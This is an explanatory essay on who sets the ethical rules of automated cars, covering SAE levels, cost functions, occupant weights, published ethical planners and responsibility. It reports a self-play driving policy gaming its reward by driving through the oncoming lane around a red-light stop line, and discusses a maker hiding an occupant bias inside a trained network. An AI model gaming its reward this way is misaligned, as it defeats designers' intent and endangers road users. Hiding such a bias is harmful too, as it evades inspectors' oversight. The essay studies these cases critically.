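# Who sets the ethical rules of learning machines, and who answers for what they do

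## What a driver hands over to an automated car

An automated car uses software to do some or all of the driving. Its behaviour comes partly from choices written in by its maker, the company that designs, trains and updates it, and partly from training on data. The user, the person the car acts for, may be a driver with a hand near the wheel or a passenger in a robotaxi. Users have ethical priorities, which are their views on how to trade risk, harm, lawfulness and convenience between themselves and other people. The car may drive by different priorities, and the user may be unable to change them but still take the blame when something goes wrong. The same problem arises when software advises a patient or runs errands on a computer, but there is more evidence about cars.

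### The gap left for a cyclist

A car that comes up behind a slow cyclist on a two-lane road can pass with plenty of room by crossing the centre line, though the markings may forbid it. It can also squeeze by within the lane, or wait. Waiting delays the people in the car and leaves the cyclist with a car close behind.

Human drivers decide every day how much room to leave when they overtake a cyclist, and they don't always leave enough. *A Geometry-Informed Computer Vision Method for Detecting and Examining Overtaking Vehicles* (2026) reports clearances measured from a bicycle, which averaged 169 cm. A third of the passes were closer than five feet (152 cm), the legal minimum in several US jurisdictions. The closest was 88 cm, where a wobble by either the driver or the cyclist could have caused a collision.

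*Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation based on a real incident in which Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta, a system that steers and controls speed under a human's supervision, stayed behind a cyclist on a no-passing road. In the simulation, the cyclist rides at 5 km/h, the speed limit is 30 km/h and there is no oncoming traffic. The car can stay behind or pass with a small, medium or large gap, the last of which takes it well into the opposite lane. Each option gets a score between 0 and 1 from three standpoints: a policymaker who wants the car in its lane, a driver who wants to make progress, and a cyclist who wants room and dislikes being followed. The final score is a weighted average of these. With equal weights, the small-gap pass scored highest and staying behind scored lowest, but other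 options scored highest when the weights changed.

The result favouring the small gap deserves some suspicion because the formulas use the same constant, 0.2, for every standpoint. If distances are in metres and times in seconds, a metre of missing clearance lowers the cyclist's score at that moment by about 18%, and one second of waiting beyond the driver's patience lowers the driver's score by the same amount. Few cyclists would accept that trade-off. The constants are for demonstration and nobody proposes to put them in a car, but any car that passes cyclists makes some such trade-off, whether or not anyone wrote it down.

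Specialists don't agree on the answer. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, showed 18 experts on automated driving a video of the cyclist case, with a double yellow line, an empty opposite lane and a passenger who has to get to a meeting. Only the expert with a legal background said outright that the car should stay behind the cyclist. Several others thought it should pass, partly because driving slowly behind a bicycle holds up traffic and can create other risks. One expert cited safety as a reason to follow, and another cited it as a reason to pass. The interviewers asked what would happen next, not what should happen, so the opinions on what the car should do come only from experts who volunteered them. The experts were also recruited through professional contacts, and the views of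 18 such people don't show what the public thinks.

Little of the public argument about automated cars has been about what a driver hands over. Basl and Behrends observe in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* that accident scenarios have dominated it, particularly versions of the trolley problem, the thought experiment in which a bystander can divert a runaway tram from five people onto one. In the car version, a child runs out in front of a tunnel and the car must either hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its occupant.

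Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, finds such cases somewhat useful as stress tests, because they can expose flaws in rules that sound reasonable. A car programmed to maximise overall safety, if forced to hit one of two motorcyclists, would hit the one wearing a helmet because that rider is likelier to survive. But the cases allow only two options, with certain outcomes and perfect knowledge, and most drivers will never be in a fatal collision, let alone one that leaves time to think. Nearly all driving involves choosing a position in the lane, a distance to the car in front and a buffer around pedestrians, and each of these choices shifts some risk of a crash from one person to another. Goodall takes an example from a patent, in which a car in the middle lane of a freeway has a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. Moving slightly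 towards the small car makes a severe crash less likely. Over millions of miles, it also means slightly fewer crashes for truck drivers than for drivers of small cars, who never agreed to this.

Nobody in this debate has counted how often everyday trade-offs and forced crashes occur, but the trade-offs are clearly more common, since every trip requires a following distance. Automation changes the scale of these choices, because each human driver decides how much room to give a cyclist, while a maker's decision applies to every car that runs the software.

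### What the user keeps at each level

How much the driver hands over depends on the kind of automation. The usual scale has six levels and comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary of the engineering association SAE International.

| Level | Who drives | Who supervises | What the user can still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
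| 0 | The human; the car may warn or brake in an emergency | The human | Everything |
| 1 | The human, with the system handling either steering or speed | The human | Everything the system doesn't handle, and when to switch it on or off |
| 2 | The system steers and controls speed; the human watches the road and still counts as the driver | The human, constantly | When to switch it on or off, and when to take over, at any moment |
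| 3 | The system, in limited conditions | Nobody, but the user must be ready to take over on request | Whether to switch it on; switching it off works at once |
| 4 | The system, in limited conditions | Nobody in the car needs to | Whether to start it; the user may ask it to stop or to hand over, and it may delay handing over |
| 5 | The system, wherever a typical human could drive | Nobody in the car needs to | The same as at Level 4 |

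People often call Level 2 "driver assistance", although SAE gives that name to Level 1. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the SAE standard, separates assistance from automated driving with the rule "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving." Automated driving begins at Level 3, which includes the Mercedes-Benz system that German regulators approved in 2021 for slow, heavy motorway traffic. Robotaxis that work only within a set area are at Level 4.

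A Level 2 driver who thinks the car is about to pass a cyclist too closely can take the wheel. At Level 3 the user has no duty to watch and may not notice the cyclist at all, but can still take back control immediately by switching the system off. A robotaxi passenger can request a stop. If the passenger asks to drive instead, the system may delay the request, and it gives up control only once the car has stopped safely or a driver has taken over. At every level the user chooses where to go and when to travel. SAE's definition of the driving task excludes these choices.

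The scale does not cover how the car drives. Two Level 4 cars could treat the same cyclist differently and both fit the definition. The maker decides which level a feature has and what counts as using it properly. A Level 2 driver who stops watching the road is neglecting the role of driver but still holds it.

Many people don't know which role they have. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, cite a survey, taken before any Level 3 car had reached the European market, in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car. They say the confusion is worst between Levels 1 and 3, where most cars on sale fall. Newer Level 2 systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel may make it worse, because they feel much like Level 3 to the driver.

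### Written rules and learned policies

Engineers can give a car written rules for passing a cyclist, such as leaving at least a metre and a half and never crossing a solid line. They can also write a cost function, a formula that scores each possible path so that the car can take the one with the lowest score. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) describes another simulation of the cyclist case, in which the planner gives each path a weighted score based on its length, smoothness, clearance from obstacles and breaches of traffic rules. Engineers set the weights. Goodall favours explicit calculations like these because investigators can look up why a car acted as it did in a crash and change the numbers. But people who write rules can't foresee every road. Suryana and colleagues remark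 that automated cars often appear to keep strictly to traffic rules where a sensible human would bend them.

A learned policy maps what the car senses to what it does, and engineers produce it by training instead of by writing rules. It is usually a neural network, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. No single number specifies the gap the car leaves for cyclists, so engineers have to measure it by testing the car around real or simulated cyclists.

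In imitation learning, engineers collect examples of driving and train the system to do what the driver did in each situation. The system learns the drivers' habits along with their skill. If the examples were the passes measured from that bicycle, nothing in them would indicate that five feet is a limit.

In reinforcement learning, the system tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward based on the results. Training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. Engineers might reward progress and penalise collisions, and the system settles on a gap from those rewards and penalties without anyone demonstrating the right one.

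Examples can also carry written explanations. One scene in *DriveFoundry* (2026) shows a narrow space between parked cars and an oncoming vehicle. The notes call for a small shift away from the parked cars "only while enough clearance remains", and otherwise for slowing down and waiting. They give no figure for "enough", so a person would supply one from experience, while a trained system has to get one from its other examples. Makers often combine learning with written rules. A learned policy proposes paths and the rules exclude some of them, so both may affect how a car passes a cyclist.

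### How control shrank

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) starts with the example of a hammer. Its user controls it completely, understands why it works, and knows both the rule against hitting people with it and the emergency in which they would break that rule. As machines grew more complicated, long before cars could steer themselves, users no longer understood the details of how their machines worked. Few drivers could explain how pressing the brake pedal slows a modern car, yet they still decide for themselves whether to obey the speed limit. A self-driving car takes over that decision too, because anyone who delegates the driving must also delegate following the traffic rules. In a fully autonomous system, software replaces the human and chooses its own actions.

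Automation changes things for the cyclist when the driver hands over decisions about the rules of the road. A driver using cruise control can still judge that an empty road justifies crossing a double yellow line. Once the car makes that decision, the maker has to permit the crossing in all its cars, forbid it in all of them, or leave it to whatever behavior training produced. In return, users get free time, and people who cannot drive get a way to travel.

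Fisher and colleagues wrote in 2020 that a self-driving car was neither designed nor expected to make moral decisions, and that in a dangerous failure or a dilemma responsibility passes to the human. This view is hard to reconcile with other sources. If lane position and following distance are moral choices, as Goodall argues, the car makes moral choices the whole time it drives. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) argues the same about simple manoeuvres and adds that human drivers will not be able to oversee the decisions involved. At Level 4, the only human present may be a passenger, who under SAE's definition need not respond to a failure.

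### Causing harm and answering for it

Suppose a Level 2 car passes a cyclist with 88 cm of clearance while its driver is looking at a phone. The cyclist swerves around a pothole, and they collide. The software's path, the driver's inattention, the pothole and the swerve all helped cause the harm. Something can be a cause without being a person, and causing harm isn't enough to put someone at fault.

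Moral responsibility also requires that a person knew enough, or should have known enough, and had enough control to have acted differently. A driver with half a second's warning may not meet that standard, while an engineer who knew that the car passed too closely and released the software anyway may meet it without having been in the car. Motive and belief matter too. Fisher and colleagues contrast a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit on record with one that speeds because its software rated a brief burst of speed as the best way to avoid a crash. An investigator would want to question different people in each case, and ask them different things.

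People blame someone when they accuse, resent or report them, and they can blame the wrong person. Blame also differs from how responsible the driver feels. Kim and colleagues cite research in which drivers felt less responsible for driving safely when a system's name contained "auto" or "automatic" instead of "assist", although the name did not change their duties.

Liability is a legal duty to pay for a harm or bear a penalty. A legislature can place it on someone who did nothing wrong, such as the car's owner, so that an injured cyclist gets compensation. SAE describes its levels of driving automation as technical, not legal, so who counts as the driver under the standard doesn't determine who is liable.

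A court may order payment for a crash for which no one deserves blame, or the public may blame a driver who could not have prevented it. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when blame seems called for but no one had the control or foresight to deserve it. In *Ethics and Self-driving Cars*, a white paper commissioned by the Dutch road authority, Santoni de Sio (2016) called for new schemes of legal responsibility, in both criminal law and compensation law, to be introduced together with the cars to prevent such gaps.

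Any gap that an automated car leaves a cyclist raises the questions of who chose the rules the car drives by, what training added to them, what the user can change, and who answers for the result.

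## How designers' choices become the machine's ethical rules

The rules an automated car drives by start in the planner, the part of the software that decides where the car goes next and how fast. Planners differ, but a common design repeats four steps many times during a trip:

1. The planner generates candidate paths for the next few seconds. Some stay in the lane, some move over and some slow down.
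2. It predicts where everyone else is likely to go, and estimates for each candidate how likely a collision is and how bad it would be.
3. It scores each candidate with a cost function. Risk raises the score, and so do delay and harsh braking.
4. The car sets off along the candidate with the lowest score, and a moment later the planner starts again.

Designers make ethical choices at every step. If they program the car never to generate a path that crosses a solid line, it will wait behind a cyclist whatever its cost function, the formula that scores possible paths. If its predictions assume that cyclists ride straight, a tight pass will look safer than it is. But the cost function is where designers weigh one person's risk against another's, and they have to assign a number to each.

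### The bus on the bridge

Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, writes a primitive version of the scoring step as

f(X) = Σ s(x) · P(x | X)

X is the set of outcomes that could follow from one path, and x is one of them. P(x | X) is the probability of that outcome if the car takes the path, and s(x) is its severity. For each path, the planner multiplies each outcome's severity by its probability and adds up the results. It then picks the path with the lowest total.

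In Goodall's example, a car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can swerve left off the bridge, which guarantees a severe single-vehicle crash. It can hit the bus head-on, which causes a moderate crash for both vehicles. Or it can try to squeeze past on the right. If the bus returns to its own lane, nobody gets hurt, but it has drifted so far that it probably won't. If it doesn't, the vehicles collide at an offset, which is more likely to injure people than a full frontal crash.

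Suppose, using invented numbers, that the bus has a 20% chance of swinging back, and that harm to the car's only occupant scores 10 in a severe crash and 4 in a moderate one. If only the occupant counts, leaving the bridge scores 10, squeezing past scores 8 (80% of 10) and the head-on crash scores 4, so the car hits the bus. If 20 bus passengers also count, each adding half a point in a moderate crash and a full point in a severe one, the head-on crash scores 14 and squeezing past scores 24. Leaving the bridge still scores 10, so the car drives off it. Counting the passengers changes the severities but not the probabilities.

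Goodall calls the probabilities the most technically complex part of the formula and severity the "most morally difficult component". Engineers can improve a probability estimate with better sensors and more crash data, but these can't determine how many moderate injuries equal a death, or whether it matters that the passengers are children. A human driver on the bridge would have to react on the spot, while the programmers of an automated car decided how to weigh the harms months or years earlier, without knowing about this bridge or this bus.

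### The occupant weight

The same thing happens with smaller risks. Suppose a car can brake in its lane or swerve. Braking gives the people in the car a 2% risk of serious harm, perhaps because a van is close behind, and gives a nearby cyclist a 0.5% risk. Swerving cuts the occupants' risk to 0.5% but raises the cyclist's to 3%. The harm is equally severe in every case, so the choice depends only on the occupant weight, which is how much risk to people in the car counts relative to the same risk to people outside it.

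| Occupant weight | Score for braking | Score for swerving | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | 0.5 + 3 = 3.5 | Brakes |
| 1.5 | 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 | 0.75 + 3 = 3.75 | Brakes |
| 2 | 4 + 0.5 = 4.5 | 1 + 3 = 4 | Swerves |

Swerving adds 2.5 percentage points to the cyclist's risk and takes 1.5 off the occupants', so the two scores are equal when the weight is 2.5 ÷ 1.5, or about 1.67, and the car swerves at any higher weight. In a thousand such encounters with one person in each car, braking would seriously injure about 20 occupants and 5 cyclists, while swerving would seriously injure about 5 occupants and 30 cyclists. A maker that raised the weight from 1.6 to 1.7 would therefore spare about 15 occupants and seriously injure about 25 more cyclists.

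The user sees neither the weight nor the threshold, and can learn little about them by watching the car. In this encounter, a car with a weight of 1.6 behaves exactly like one with a weight of 1. The threshold also changes from one encounter to the next because it depends on the risks.

A carmaker can favour a car's occupants without explicitly giving them more weight. If the car's planning software adds up risk person by person, a second passenger facing the same risk as the first doubles the occupants' total, and the car swerves even though everyone counts equally. If the software treats each vehicle as one road user, the second passenger makes no difference. Both methods sound fair, and an engineer might choose between them without thinking of it as an ethical decision.

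Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, points out that a system built to minimise the total number of crashes could still move harm from vehicle occupants to more vulnerable road users. Counting crashes can hide this shift. Hölzer argues that cars should brake by default in crash scenarios instead of taking evasive action. In the example above, the car would then brake whatever the weight, and the occupants would bear the 2% risk.

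### A planner with its principles written down

Makers don't publish their cost functions, but some academics do. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes an open-source planner from the Technical University of Munich that is meant to spread risk fairly. For every candidate path, the planner calculates each road user's risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm.

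Harm is the probability, from 0 to 1, of a serious injury or worse, estimated from US crash records. It depends on the masses and speeds of the two parties, the angle between them and the part of the vehicle that takes the impact. If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, the formula assigns 94% of the relative speed to the cyclist because the cyclist is so much lighter. The planner uses separate curves for people with a vehicle body around them and people without one. It ignores age, gender and damage to property.

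The planner then applies five principles:

- **Maximum acceptable risk.** A path that exceeds a set limit is available only if there is no path within it. In one illustration, overtaking cyclists breaks the limit, so the car stays behind them.
- **Overall risk.** The score goes up with the average risk across all road users.
- **Equality.** It goes up with the differences between their risks.
- **The worst-off.** It goes up with the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely. This principle comes from the philosopher John Rawls.
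- **Responsibility.** The planner discounts the risk of someone who helped create the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule. Drivers of motor vehicles always carry a little responsibility because of the mass they bring onto the road. The discount can never reach 100%.

As long as some path is within the limit, comfort and progress count in the score too. When none is, only risk counts.

In the braking example, the average risk is 1.25% for braking and 1.75% for swerving. The gap in risk between the occupants and the cyclist is 1.5 points for braking and 2.5 for swerving, so both principles favour braking. The worst-off principle makes no difference, because either choice could end in serious harm. If the limit were anywhere between 2% and 3%, it would decide the case alone by ruling out swerving, however much weight the occupants were given.

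Taking responsibility into account can reverse the result. If the cyclist has run a red light and the planner discounts the cyclist's risk by more than 40%, the overall-risk term favours swerving. Counting the cyclist at 60% has the same effect as an occupant weight of 1.67, though the two sound very different. The equality term would still favour braking, so the choice depends on how much weight each principle gets.

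Some of the principles may also directly oppose each other in certain scenarios, an objection by Lando Kirchmair and Norbert Paulo that Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) cite in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*. Suppose one path gives both the occupants and the cyclist a 2% risk, while another gives the occupants 0.5% and the cyclist 1.8%. The second path is safer for everybody. But with equal weights, the overall-risk and equality terms add up to 2 + 0 = 2 for the first path and 1.15 + 1.3 = 2.45 for the second, so the planner takes the first path unless comfort or progress changes the result. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. A lower weight on equality would avoid the problem here, but somebody has to choose that weight.

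Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights and the risk limit to a future social consensus. For their tests, they weighted the principles equally and ran 2,000 simulated scenarios from the United States, Europe and China, some recorded on real roads and some designed to be dangerous. They compared the ethical planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk.

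Most risks were close to zero under all three planners, so the comparison uses the 100 highest values for each group of road users. The ethical planner left the car with about the same risk as the selfish one and significantly reduced the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. They still faced more risk than people in cars because collisions hurt them more. But in the simulated crashes, the ethical and selfish planners caused similar amounts of harm to people outside the car as a whole. There were few crashes to compare, and the other road users followed fixed paths without reacting to the car. Because they didn't react, the tests also left out the responsibility principle, which may be the most contentious of the five.

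TUM's announcement *Autonomous driving* (2023) describes a car preparing to overtake a bicycle while a truck approaches. In unclear cases, the car waits until the risk to everyone is acceptable. At the time of the announcement, the planning software had run only in simulation, and the university intended to test it on the road in a research vehicle.

### Later planners

In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) used three of these principles (overall risk, equality and the worst-off) to train a planner by reinforcement learning. The planner earned rewards for driving well but had to keep its average ethical cost below a limit.

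The rewards also involve moral judgments. The car gains 25 points for arriving and loses 10 for hitting another vehicle. It loses 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, the same penalty as for leaving the road. The ethical cost is added to these penalties, and a crash also ends the trip, so the car loses its chance of earning the 25 points. Still, an engineer has to set figures like these before training can start.

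Li and Okhrin trained the planner on 1,300 traffic scenes recorded by the robotaxi company Waymo and tested it on 75 new ones. They also trained a selfish version, penalized only for the car's own risk, and a standard version with no penalty for risk.

| Version | Average risk to others (strict / middle / loose limit) | Average risk to the car (strict / middle / loose limit) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.398 (no limit) | 0.082 (no limit) |
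| Selfish | 0.099 / 0.157 / 0.119 | 0.041 / 0.044 / 0.025 |
| Ethical | 0.071 / 0.088 / 0.099 | 0.029 / 0.031 / 0.031 |

The ethical version put others at less risk than the selfish one under every limit, and it was also safer for the car under two of the three. If that held up on real roads, makers would have to sacrifice less of their customers' safety than the braking example suggests. But the risks varied widely between scenes, and the spread was often about as large as the average. The comparison may also favour the ethical version. Both versions had the same cost limits, but the ethical cost added up three terms and the selfish cost had only one, so the limit may have restrained the ethical version more.

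In one test scene, the car came up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road with heavy oncoming traffic. The standard version tried to overtake, leaving very little room. The ethical version stayed behind, although its cost function gave cyclists no special priority.

Tolksdorf and colleagues found a different gap in the Munich planner. It estimates everyone's risk from the car's information, but other road users have less information about the car. The car may calculate that it can safely cut in from a driver's blind spot, yet still alarm the driver, who didn't know it was there. Their own planner therefore makes two estimates for each possible collision, one from the car's point of view and one from the other road user's.

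They tested three versions in 683 simulated scenarios. An egoistic version counted only the estimated risk to the car, an altruistic version counted only the estimated risk to other road users, and a collective version averaged the two, equivalent to an occupant weight of 1. Compared with the egoistic version, the collective one raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic version produced the most total risk because it exposed the car to a lot of danger and did little more to protect anyone else.

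Those percentages suggest a worthwhile trade-off in a limited set of scenarios. Four-fifths took place at T-junctions, and the other vehicles never reacted to the car. Because hardly any models exist of how well other people can predict an automated car, the researchers set that uncertainty by hand at three levels, and the size of the benefit depended on the level they chose.

### Two glimpses of what makers choose

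Companies seldom discuss these choices in public. At the Paris motor show in October 2016, Christoph von Hugo, a safety manager at Mercedes-Benz, told *Car and Driver* that if a car could be sure of saving only one person, it should save the one inside. News outlets ran headlines saying that Mercedes would put its customers ahead of pedestrians. Its parent company, Daimler, replied that the magazine had misquoted von Hugo, that neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to weigh human lives, and that choosing one person over another would be illegal in Germany.

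Von Hugo's original remark is less clear than the headlines, because his reasoning was partly about certainty. A car that sacrifices its occupants can't predict whether the people it swerved to avoid will survive, but it can predict fairly well how to protect the people inside it. In Goodall's formula, that is a claim about P(x | X), not s(x). A car following this reasoning could give its occupants a weight of 1 and still save them most of the time, because it predicts their fate better than that of people outside.

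Daimler's correction also leaves the question unanswered, because a company that refuses to rank lives must still decide how its cars handle a 2% risk to one person and a 3% risk to another. The selfish planner in the Munich tests left out the risk to cyclists, though nothing in it stated that cyclists matter less.

In a second example, from everyday driving, Waymo acknowledged in 2025 that it was making its robotaxis more assertive. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that cars once known for their caution were driving more like the people around them in San Francisco. Waymo said that very passive cars hold up traffic, and that it couldn't operate at scale in a busy city without a change.

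Nobody outside the company can say how this affected the risks, because "assertive" could describe several different changes. Waymo might have penalized delay more heavily, accepted smaller gaps or improved its predictions so that the same gaps became safer. In one merging scenario that Tolksdorf and colleagues simulated, the collective planner sped up and took a narrow gap when other drivers could easily predict its movements, and dropped back to a wider gap when they couldn't. So a car can become more assertive while still giving full weight to other people's risk, or by giving that risk less weight.

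Making an automated vehicle drive more like the people nearby also raises the question of how strictly it should follow traffic rules. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) gives the example of whether to stop completely at an empty junction.

### Why the rules are hard to see

Holstein, Dodig-Crnkovic and Pelliccione (2021) observe in *Steps Towards Real-world Ethics for Self-driving Cars* that the source code of automated cars is typically proprietary, and that legislators have chosen to look at how the cars behave instead of inspecting the code. Openness has to be weighed against copyright, corporate secrets and security. It is also unclear who would have to be open, since many suppliers provide software and hardware for one car, and even an ordinary car often has more than 100 electronic control units.

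People could remove much of this kind of opacity if they wanted to. The Munich planner is public, including its formulas. A regulator could demand the same information from a company, in confidence if necessary.

Héder (2020) argues in *The epistemic opacity of autonomous systems and the ethical consequences* that disclosure wouldn't be enough, because the designers don't fully know how their own system will behave. Engineering teams are so large that no one person understands the whole car. Its layers, from the body and the computer chips up to the driving software, affect each other in ways that no single team's plans describe.

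Some of the examples are mundane. Suppose a maker tests a bright yellow car and then sells the same model in pale grey. Pedestrians see the grey car less easily, and it hits more of them, though the code is the same. Processors also slow down when hot to prevent damage, so on a warm day the car may do fewer calculations and recognise the same scene less well.

Héder also draws on the philosopher Michael Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge, which is skill that people can't fully put into words, such as riding a bicycle. Engineers rely on a good deal of it when they tune a car until it drives well. Héder applies the idea to the machines themselves, because a trained system can drive skilfully without containing any written account of how.

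Héder concludes that many of these obstacles are intrinsic to designing autonomous systems, so there is no hope of overcoming them. That is wrong if we only want to know which occupant weight the maker wrote down, because the weight is a number in a file, and Héder accepts that software is knowable "down to the last bit". A learned policy, though, may contain no such number.

Héder is right if the question is exactly what a car will do on a particular afternoon, with a particular cyclist and a warm processor. Engineers could remove some of the uncertainty, for instance by limiting the processor to the speed it can sustain in the worst heat, but the car would then lose the extra calculations that sometimes help it recognise a person. They can also test different paint colours once someone suspects that colour matters, but they cannot list beforehand everything that will matter.

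Makers and regulators mostly need to know how the car tends to share out risk over thousands of encounters. The planner tests give Héder some support here. Geisslinger and colleagues published their code and chose their own weights, yet for people outside the car as a group, the ethical planner's advantage in calculated risk largely disappeared when the researchers added up the injuries. Li and Okhrin got a stranger result from a simplified planner with no memory of earlier moments. They trained one copy with the ethical cost and another with the selfish cost. Although the ethical cost expressed the rule the designers wanted, the copy trained with it put other people at more risk, on average, than the selfish copy did under all three limits (0.213 against 0.158 under the strictest).

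But they found this out by running the planner through 75 scenes and measuring the risks, without needing to understand how it worked. Héder similarly recommends testing systems with people to see which ones they feel able to predict. Such tests can miss rare situations, and a software update may make old results useless. They can still catch a car that regularly passes cyclists too closely, whether its maker chose that gap or the system learned the habit in training, as Goodall warns can happen with self-protection.

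## How a learning system can come to favour its own occupants

A planner with a written cost function favours its occupants when somebody sets the occupant weight above 1. A learned policy may drive the same way without containing any such number. In the braking example, it might swerve towards the cyclist, as a planner with a weight above 1.67 would.

Training can lead a driving system to favour the car's occupants in four ways. The system may copy drivers who protect themselves, earn rewards only for its own results, or learn from the reactions of the people inside the car. Or the maker may deliberately train in the bias. These biases differ from a machine's resistance to being switched off because they protect the people in the car, not the software.

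### Copying drivers who protect themselves

In imitation learning, the network trains on recordings of drivers until it gives their actions a high probability. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, use a standard formula for this, known as an imitation loss:

L = −Σ log π(a | o)

Here o is what the car senses at one moment, a is what the driver did, and π(a | o) is the probability the policy gives that action. The sum covers every recorded moment, and training adjusts the network to minimise L.

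Suppose the recordings include 100 nearly identical emergencies. In 80 of them the driver swerved away from a truck and towards a cyclist, and in the other 20 the driver braked. The formula has no term for harm, so L is lowest when the policy gives swerving a probability of 80%, whatever happened to the cyclists. If every car in a fleet used this policy and always took the most probable action, they would all swerve every time.

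Goodall gives the example of a driver who pushes a neighbouring car into oncoming traffic to avoid a crash. People may do that in a panic without thinking it right, and a system that imitates them learns the behaviour but not their misgivings.

Drivers also have considerate habits, such as braking to let strangers turn across them, and Tolksdorf and colleagues cite research in which people accepted some risk to themselves for the benefit of others. A system that imitates drivers would copy this behaviour as well. Because emergencies are rare, a policy may have few to learn from. Its behaviour in an emergency would then depend on how it generalises from ordinary driving, which nobody can work out from the recordings alone.

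### Rewarding the car only for its own results

A reward formula for reinforcement learning can be very short. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) has this one:

r = 1.0 × [goal reached] − 0.75 × [collision] − 0.75 × [left the road]

Each bracket equals 1 if the event happens to the car and 0 if it doesn't. The car gets no penalty if a cyclist rides into a ditch to avoid it, and it gets the same penalty for hitting a cyclist as for hitting a truck.

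Suppose a car behind a slow cyclist has a 90% chance of reaching its goal in time if it waits, and is certain to reach it if it squeezes past. Waiting is worth 0.9 on average. Passing is worth 1 − 0.75p, where p is the chance of hitting the cyclist, because a car in this simulator can continue to its goal after a collision. Training therefore favours passing whenever p is below about 13%. The researchers wrote the formula for simulated traffic, and a larger collision penalty would rule out the most dangerous passes, but it still wouldn't count a cyclist forced into the ditch without being hit.

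A selfish reward partly protects other people, because most collisions are bad for both sides. That helps explain why Li and Okhrin's selfish planner put others at much less risk than the version with no penalty for risk. This protection weakens when the danger falls mainly on someone else. In one T-junction scene that Tolksdorf and colleagues simulated, the egoistic planner turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the collective planner let the vehicle go first.

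Policies also exploit gaps that designers left by accident. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained a policy on a map of Tartu, Estonia, by self-play, meaning that copies of the same policy drove all the moving vehicles. The reward included a penalty for crossing a stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the policy sometimes drove around it through the oncoming lane. The researchers estimated that about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they examined in later tests were of this kind.

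The driving policy received no reward for stopping at stop signs, because its map didn't distinguish them from yield signs. In 62% of the 117 stop-sign violations reviewed, the car had nobody to give way to. In 24% it gave way but stopped in the wrong place, and in 14% it drove on and created a dangerous situation. The policy had learned to yield from the collision penalty alone, which worked most of the time.

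That penalty has moral implications of its own, because it grows with the car's speed but is the same for hitting a bicycle as for hitting a bus. At 10 metres per second, its maximum is eight times the reward for reaching a waypoint.

### Learning from the people inside

Makers can also train a system on its occupants' reactions, as Tesla does with drivers' interventions. The training data record when people braked, took the wheel or complained. Each of these counts as a sign that the car did something wrong. Training makes that behaviour less likely, so the car learns to drive in ways its occupants seldom interrupt.

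Cyclists have no brake pedal in the car. The invented figures below show how much that could matter.

| Per 100 encounters with a slow cyclist | Close pass | Waiting behind |
|---|---|---|
| Occupants who intervene | 5 | 20 |
| Cyclists who would object if they could | 60 | 10 |
| Both together | 65 | 30 |

Occupants object 5 times to the close pass and 20 times to waiting, so training based only on their objections favours the close pass. Including everybody's objections favours waiting, which draws 30 compared with 65 for the close pass.

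Occupants can teach the system some consideration for cyclists, as when a driver supervising a Level 2 car brakes because a cyclist looks frightened. But a robotaxi passenger on their phone is more likely to notice a delay than to notice a cyclist wobbling behind the car. And when a car cuts in from another driver's blind spot, its occupants may have no reason to object, because they were never in much danger. The size of this effect in practice is unknown, and the argument for it rests on who can give feedback rather than on a measurement.

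### A bias built in on purpose

Goodall points out that makers have a commercial reason to protect their customers first, and asks who would buy a car that might put their family at risk to save a stranger. If a maker wrote this preference into a cost function, an inspector could find the weight given to occupants' safety and object to it, but the maker could hide the same preference in a neural network.

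A maker could train a network with an occupant weight of 3 in the reward and install only the finished network in its cars. The occupant weight would remain in the training code, so an inspector who examined the car's software would find a huge list of numbers that didn't include it. Even Sisask and colleagues' networks, which are small by research standards, have about 600,000 parameters.

The maker could also get the same result without writing down a weight, by choosing which drivers to copy or which complaints to act on. From outside, such a car would look just like one that had learned the behaviour by accident.

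Goodall thought that hidden self-protection would come to light only through long-term crash trends, which seems too pessimistic for cases where the maker chose it deliberately. A regulator could demand the maker's training code and test results, and question the engineers who knew about it. An accidental bias is harder to find this way because there may be no record that anyone chose it.

### What the experiments have found

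Researchers have been measuring selfishness in traffic for some years. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, borrowed a measure from psychology called social value orientation, which describes how a person weighs their own reward against someone else's. They express it as an angle φ in the formula

g = cos φ × (reward to self) + sin φ × (reward to other)

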